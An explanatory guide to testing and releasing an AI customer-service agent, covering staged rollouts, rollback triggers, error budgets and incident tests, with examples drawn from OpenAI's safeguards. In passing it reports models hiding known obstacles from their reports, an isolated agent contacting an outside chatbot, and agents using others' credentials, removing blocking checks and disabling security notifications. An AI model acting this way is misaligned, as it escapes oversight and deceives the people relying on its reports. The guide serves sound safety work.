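OpenAI makes more than one decision before a model's public release. Its *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, divides a model's life into three stages. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a detailed Japanese news report, explains that the model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before the model can move to the next stage. "Alignment" in the table means training the model to act as its developers intend.

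| Stage | Use | Main protections | Evidence needed to enter the stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | Training and tests in isolated systems | Isolation and monitoring | |
| Internal use | Employees' real work, with access to the internet, Slack messages and source code | Alignment, classifiers and monitoring | Tests of alignment and of how easily monitors can detect misbehaviour, including replays of recorded programming work |
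| External use | The public | Alignment, classifiers and later investigation | More safety tests, automated attacks and a review of alerts from internal use, plus outside testers for the most capable models |

The protections change because the model gets access to more systems and more people use it. During research, OpenAI doesn't yet trust alignment alone to prevent harm, so it keeps the model off the internet. Employees can't do real work with an isolated model, so safety during internal use depends more on how the model behaves. Public release adds far more users, some of whom will try to misuse the model.

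Internal use can also reveal failures that prepared tasks miss. But OpenAI's employees aren't typical users, and the company warns that findings from its researchers' work may not apply elsewhere. If the shop let its own staff use the agent for their purchases, it could learn whether the agent handles ordinary returns, but little about how it handles customers who barely know the returns policy or want to cheat.

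#### How much is public as numbers

OpenAI has published more about its procedures than about the thresholds a model must meet. Its Preparedness Framework requires the company to have "sufficiently minimized" the risks of a highly capable model before deploying it, which leaves room for judgement. The account in 日本時事新聞 includes a time limit for stopping a model, but no maximum failure rate for entering a stage.

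OpenAI publishes some test results. Its *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as Sol, another OpenAI model, in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal programming tasks. This is good evidence of an improvement, but the lower rate could still be unacceptable.

Published numbers alone may not be enough to decide a release. They can miss a problem, and nobody had a number for sycophancy in April 2025. A developer can also train a model to meet a public threshold without making it safer. But without published numbers, outsiders can't tell whether a later model met the same standard or the company relaxed it.

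OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a section on "blocker deception", in which a model conceals or misrepresents obstacles. According to OpenAI's summary of the results, quoted in thezvi's blog post *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, GPT-6.2 Astra performed much like GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave known obstacles out of its reports. OpenAI had withheld GPT-6.1 partly because of how it reported its work. GPT-6.2 may have been much better than GPT-6.1 in this respect but still worse than GPT-6, or OpenAI may have accepted a fault it had rejected in September. The published statements fit both explanations.

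The shop can avoid this uncertainty, at least internally, because the head of finance signed a numerical limit before the test.

### Releasing to a few customers first

In a staged rollout, the shop sends a small share of its traffic to the new version and widens the release if the results stay good. One per cent of its traffic is 2,000 conversations a day. Confirming a failure rate below 1 in 100,000 takes about 300,000 conversations without a failure, or 150 days at that pace. Waiting that long would make little sense, since the shop would probably change the agent again first.

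A small rollout is much better at finding large problems quickly.

| Forbidden refunds that customers receive | Expected in a week at 1% of traffic | Chance of at least one on the first day | Chance of at least one in the first week |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 conversations | 140 | Almost certain | Almost certain |
| 1 in 1,000 | 14 | 86% | Almost certain |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1.4 | 18% | 75% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.14 | 2% | 13% |

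The shop can learn more by counting every forbidden refund the agent attempts, including those the policy check or reviewers stop. At 1% of traffic, the agent proposes about 100 refunds a day, few enough for staff to examine them all. If it attempts forbidden refunds in 0.045% of conversations, as the release test suggested, staff should find about two in two days. At the old rate of 0.3%, they would find about 12. Stopping the rollout after seven attempts in two days would catch a return to the old rate about 95% of the time, and would wrongly stop a version with the lower rate about 0.3% of the time.

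Frequent outcomes can also reveal smaller changes. If 10% of customers normally ask for a person, a week at 1% of traffic measures the new version's rate to within about half a percentage point, which is enough to detect a rise to 11%. The old version should serve the other customers during the same week, so that a holiday or a delivery strike affects both versions. The shop should also randomly assign each customer account to one version. Otherwise a customer who asks again after a refusal may reach the other version, and neither version's record will show the full exchange.

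A wider release gives more evidence but puts more customers at risk. The damage before anyone reacts is roughly

extra failures = increase in failure rate × conversations per day × days until someone stops the release.

If a new version added one forbidden refund per 1,000 conversations and staff took a day to stop it, the shop would pay 2 extra refunds at 1% of traffic, 20 at 10% and 200 at full traffic. The shop can therefore run the agent for a week at 1% and a week at 10% before releasing it to everyone. It still relies on the release test to show that the agent meets the limit of 1 in 100,000, although full traffic will provide another 300,000 conversations in a day and a half. The shop can then compare its forecast with real results, as OpenAI's researchers did after their simulated deployments.

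OpenAI released its GPT-4o update to all its intended users over two days, 24 and 25 April 2025. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports that 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time. A slower rollout would have affected fewer people, but someone would still have had to look for sycophancy to find it.

### When to go back

Rollback means returning to the previous version. The shop should decide beforehand which results will trigger it, because people who have worked on a release for months tend to find reasons to wait. These triggers apply at 1% of traffic.

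| Result | Response |
|---|---|
| Seven attempted forbidden refunds in two days | Return to the old version |
| Two forbidden refunds received by customers in the first week | Return to the old version |
| Five customers wrongly refused a refund in a week | Return to the old version |
| Refunds above $8,000 in a day, twice the usual total | The payment program stops the new version's refunds |
| One disclosed home address | Shut the agent down and investigate |

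A version exactly at the limit of 1 in 100,000 would trigger the second rule less than 1% of the time. The rule for addresses needs no statistics, because one disclosure uses up the shop's tolerance for the year.

With GPT-4o, OpenAI took several days to detect the problem and undo the update. Staff monitored the new version over the weekend and by Sunday saw that something was wrong. Late that night they changed the model's standing instructions, which quickly reduced much of the harm. The full rollback began on Monday and took about 24 hours because the company wanted to avoid causing new faults. A quick partial fix is worth preparing alongside a full rollback. For the shop, it could be a switch that sends every refund to staff while the agent continues to answer questions.

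People can also be slow to act after a monitor detects a problem. On 20 September 2026, according to 日本時事新聞, an OpenAI agent that was supposed to be offline found a way to send questions to an outside chatbot during a training run. The monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes and a person began to review it three minutes later, but the run continued for about another two and a half hours. In two and a half hours at full traffic, the shop's agent pays about 1,000 refunds.

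OpenAI has since described a central control that stops a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. It acts on the servers that run the model, so it works even if a researcher's program has no stop function. The output also stops if the control itself fails. The shop's payment program can likewise refuse refunds whenever it can't reach the system that checks the triggers.

A rollback works only if the shop has kept the old model, instructions, policy pages and payment program. The shop should find out how long its provider will keep the old model available, and should practise the rollback in the test copy. Rolling back does not recover refunds that customers have already received, and staff will have to deal with promises in the new version's unfinished conversations.

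### Using an error budget

Once the agent serves everyone, the shop needs a rule for balancing new releases against reliability. *Site Reliability Engineering* (Beyer et al., eds., 2016), a book by Google engineers about keeping large online services running, describes one called the error budget. A service that must answer 99.9% of requests correctly has an error budget of 0.1%. Developers can release changes as long as some of the budget remains. When they have used it up, they stop releases while they make the service more reliable.

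The rule settles an old dispute between developers, who want to release changes, and operations staff, who have to deal with the resulting faults. It gives developers a reason to care about reliability, because faults limit their future releases. It also discourages excessive caution, since a team that never uses its budget could probably release more often.

The shop's limit of two forbidden refunds a day gives it a budget of 60 over 30 days. Suppose the agent normally pays 10 of these in a month. If a faulty update causes it to pay an extra 20 a day for two days, that uses another 40 and leaves 10 for the rest of the month. The team should probably postpone the risky model change it had planned.

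Only failures that someone finds count against the budget. Checking all 10,000 refunds a day would take too long, but staff could check a random tenth, which would take about 17 staff hours a day at a minute each. The budget then becomes 6 forbidden refunds found in 30 days. An agent failing at half the allowed rate would exceed 6 in about 3% of months, and one failing at twice the allowed rate would exceed it in about 95%. This assumes that staff recognise every forbidden refund they check.

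Error budgets work well for failures that happen often enough to measure and are mild enough to tolerate, such as forbidden $40 refunds. Each of these refunds does about the same harm, so it makes sense to add them up.

The shop tolerates one disclosed address a year. If the true rate were four a year, there would still be a 72% chance of no disclosures in any given month. After such a month, the budget would look untouched even though the system was far over its limit. The first disclosure would use up the whole budget, and stopping releases would not help the customer whose address the agent revealed. A team with an unused budget is also tempted to take risks, which is reasonable with refunds but not with someone's safety. For rare and severe failures, the shop should rely on restricted permissions and regular tests of those restrictions, and treat any disclosure as an emergency.

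### Changes that require a new test

Test results apply to the system and the conditions in which evaluators obtained them. Either can change without a formal release.

| Change | Why old results may no longer hold | Retest |
|---|---|---|
| Model version or settings | The agent may fail on different requests and produce refunds that the safeguards handle badly | Agent, policy check and reviewers, plus attacks |
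| Prompt or policy pages | A change meant for one case can affect others | Fast check, then the agent's test on fresh conversations. Retest the safeguards if new kinds of forbidden refund appear |
| Tools or permissions | The agent may gain a way to pay money or read records without passing a check | Replace the model with a program that misuses the new access, then retest the agent with it |
| Users | A new country, product or group of customers brings different requests | A fresh sample from the new group, then a separate staged rollout |
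| Volume | The same rate causes more failures, and reviewers have less time for each refund | Recalculate the limit, then retest the reviewers at the new workload |

An increase in traffic is easy to overlook because the system stays the same. If traffic doubles and the safeguards work as well as before, the limit on the agent's failure rate falls to 0.05%, but the release test showed only that the rate was below 0.08%. The evaluators would need a larger test or better safeguards.

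Several small changes also need to be tested together, as OpenAI learned from its GPT-4o update. The shop could make the same mistake by testing a friendlier prompt in March and a higher refund limit in April, each against the version live in February.

Some changes come from model suppliers. OpenAI didn't announce the GPT-4o update prominently because it expected the effect to be subtle, and later concluded that there is no such thing as a small launch. A shop that uses a supplier's model should ask for a version that won't change, if the supplier offers one, and should run its fast check every day, even when its own developers have changed nothing.

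Scheduled checks can catch slower changes in customers and their requests. Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* reports that, under EU rules, OpenAI reviews the safety reports for its most capable models at least every six months, and revises them if further training changes a model's capabilities or new connections to other systems increase the risk. The refund agent's conversations change with the seasons, so the shop might draw a new random sample of them every quarter and before each major sale.

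### How an incident becomes a test

Suppose the agent refunds a customer the full price of a three-piece cookware set when the customer has returned only the lid. The policy check approves the refund because the order is recent, belongs to the customer, and cost at least as much as the refund. A reviewer also approves it. The shop can turn this case into a permanent test.

1. Staff save the conversation, the order record, the date and the versions of every part of the system. Until there is a fix, they handle all refunds on sets themselves.
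2. Developers run the conversation 50 times in the test copy to find out how often the agent makes the mistake.
3. Evaluators write variations with other sets, other missing pieces and other wording. They keep some of these from the developers.
4. Developers change the payment program so that it compares each refund with the price of the returned piece.
5. Evaluators confirm that the old version fails the new test and that the repaired one passes, including on the variations the developers haven't seen. They also check that customers who return the whole set still get the full price.
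6. The conversation and some variations join the fast check. The policy check's own test gains some bad refunds of this kind.

The team should then find out why the release test missed the problem. If the 20,000 conversations contained hardly any returns of sets, other unusual orders may be missing too, and a better sample would find more faults than a single new test.

The variations matter because a fix can be too narrow. OpenAI disclosed a case where a user told an agent not to send Slack messages, and the agent applied this to security notifications and disabled them. A test that repeated the same words would check only whether a model had learned to handle that instruction. An agent could make a similar mistake if a user asked it to "clear these warnings" and it deleted the program that produces them.

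OpenAI turns the failures it finds into fixed sets of tasks and runs them on later models, so that staff notice if an old fault returns. It also uses AI agents to search for unreported faults. These agents vary a task, observe how the model responds and adjust their next attempt. The agents have found models using other people's credentials, removing checks that blocked them and inventing replacement records without telling the user. OpenAI's staff confirm such findings before turning them into tests.

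Evidence from incidents should also reach the people who approve the next release. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* lists monitoring after release and investigations of serious incidents as sources for its risk assessments. The company investigates safeguard failures even if no harm followed, and any employee can propose an incident for publication.

The shop can learn from near misses in the same way. At the rates in the release test, the policy check stops about 88 forbidden refunds a day, each an agent failure that costs the shop nothing. Staff can read a sample every week and group the refunds by trigger. If a new group appears, developers can repair the fault before a forbidden refund gets past both the check and the reviewers.
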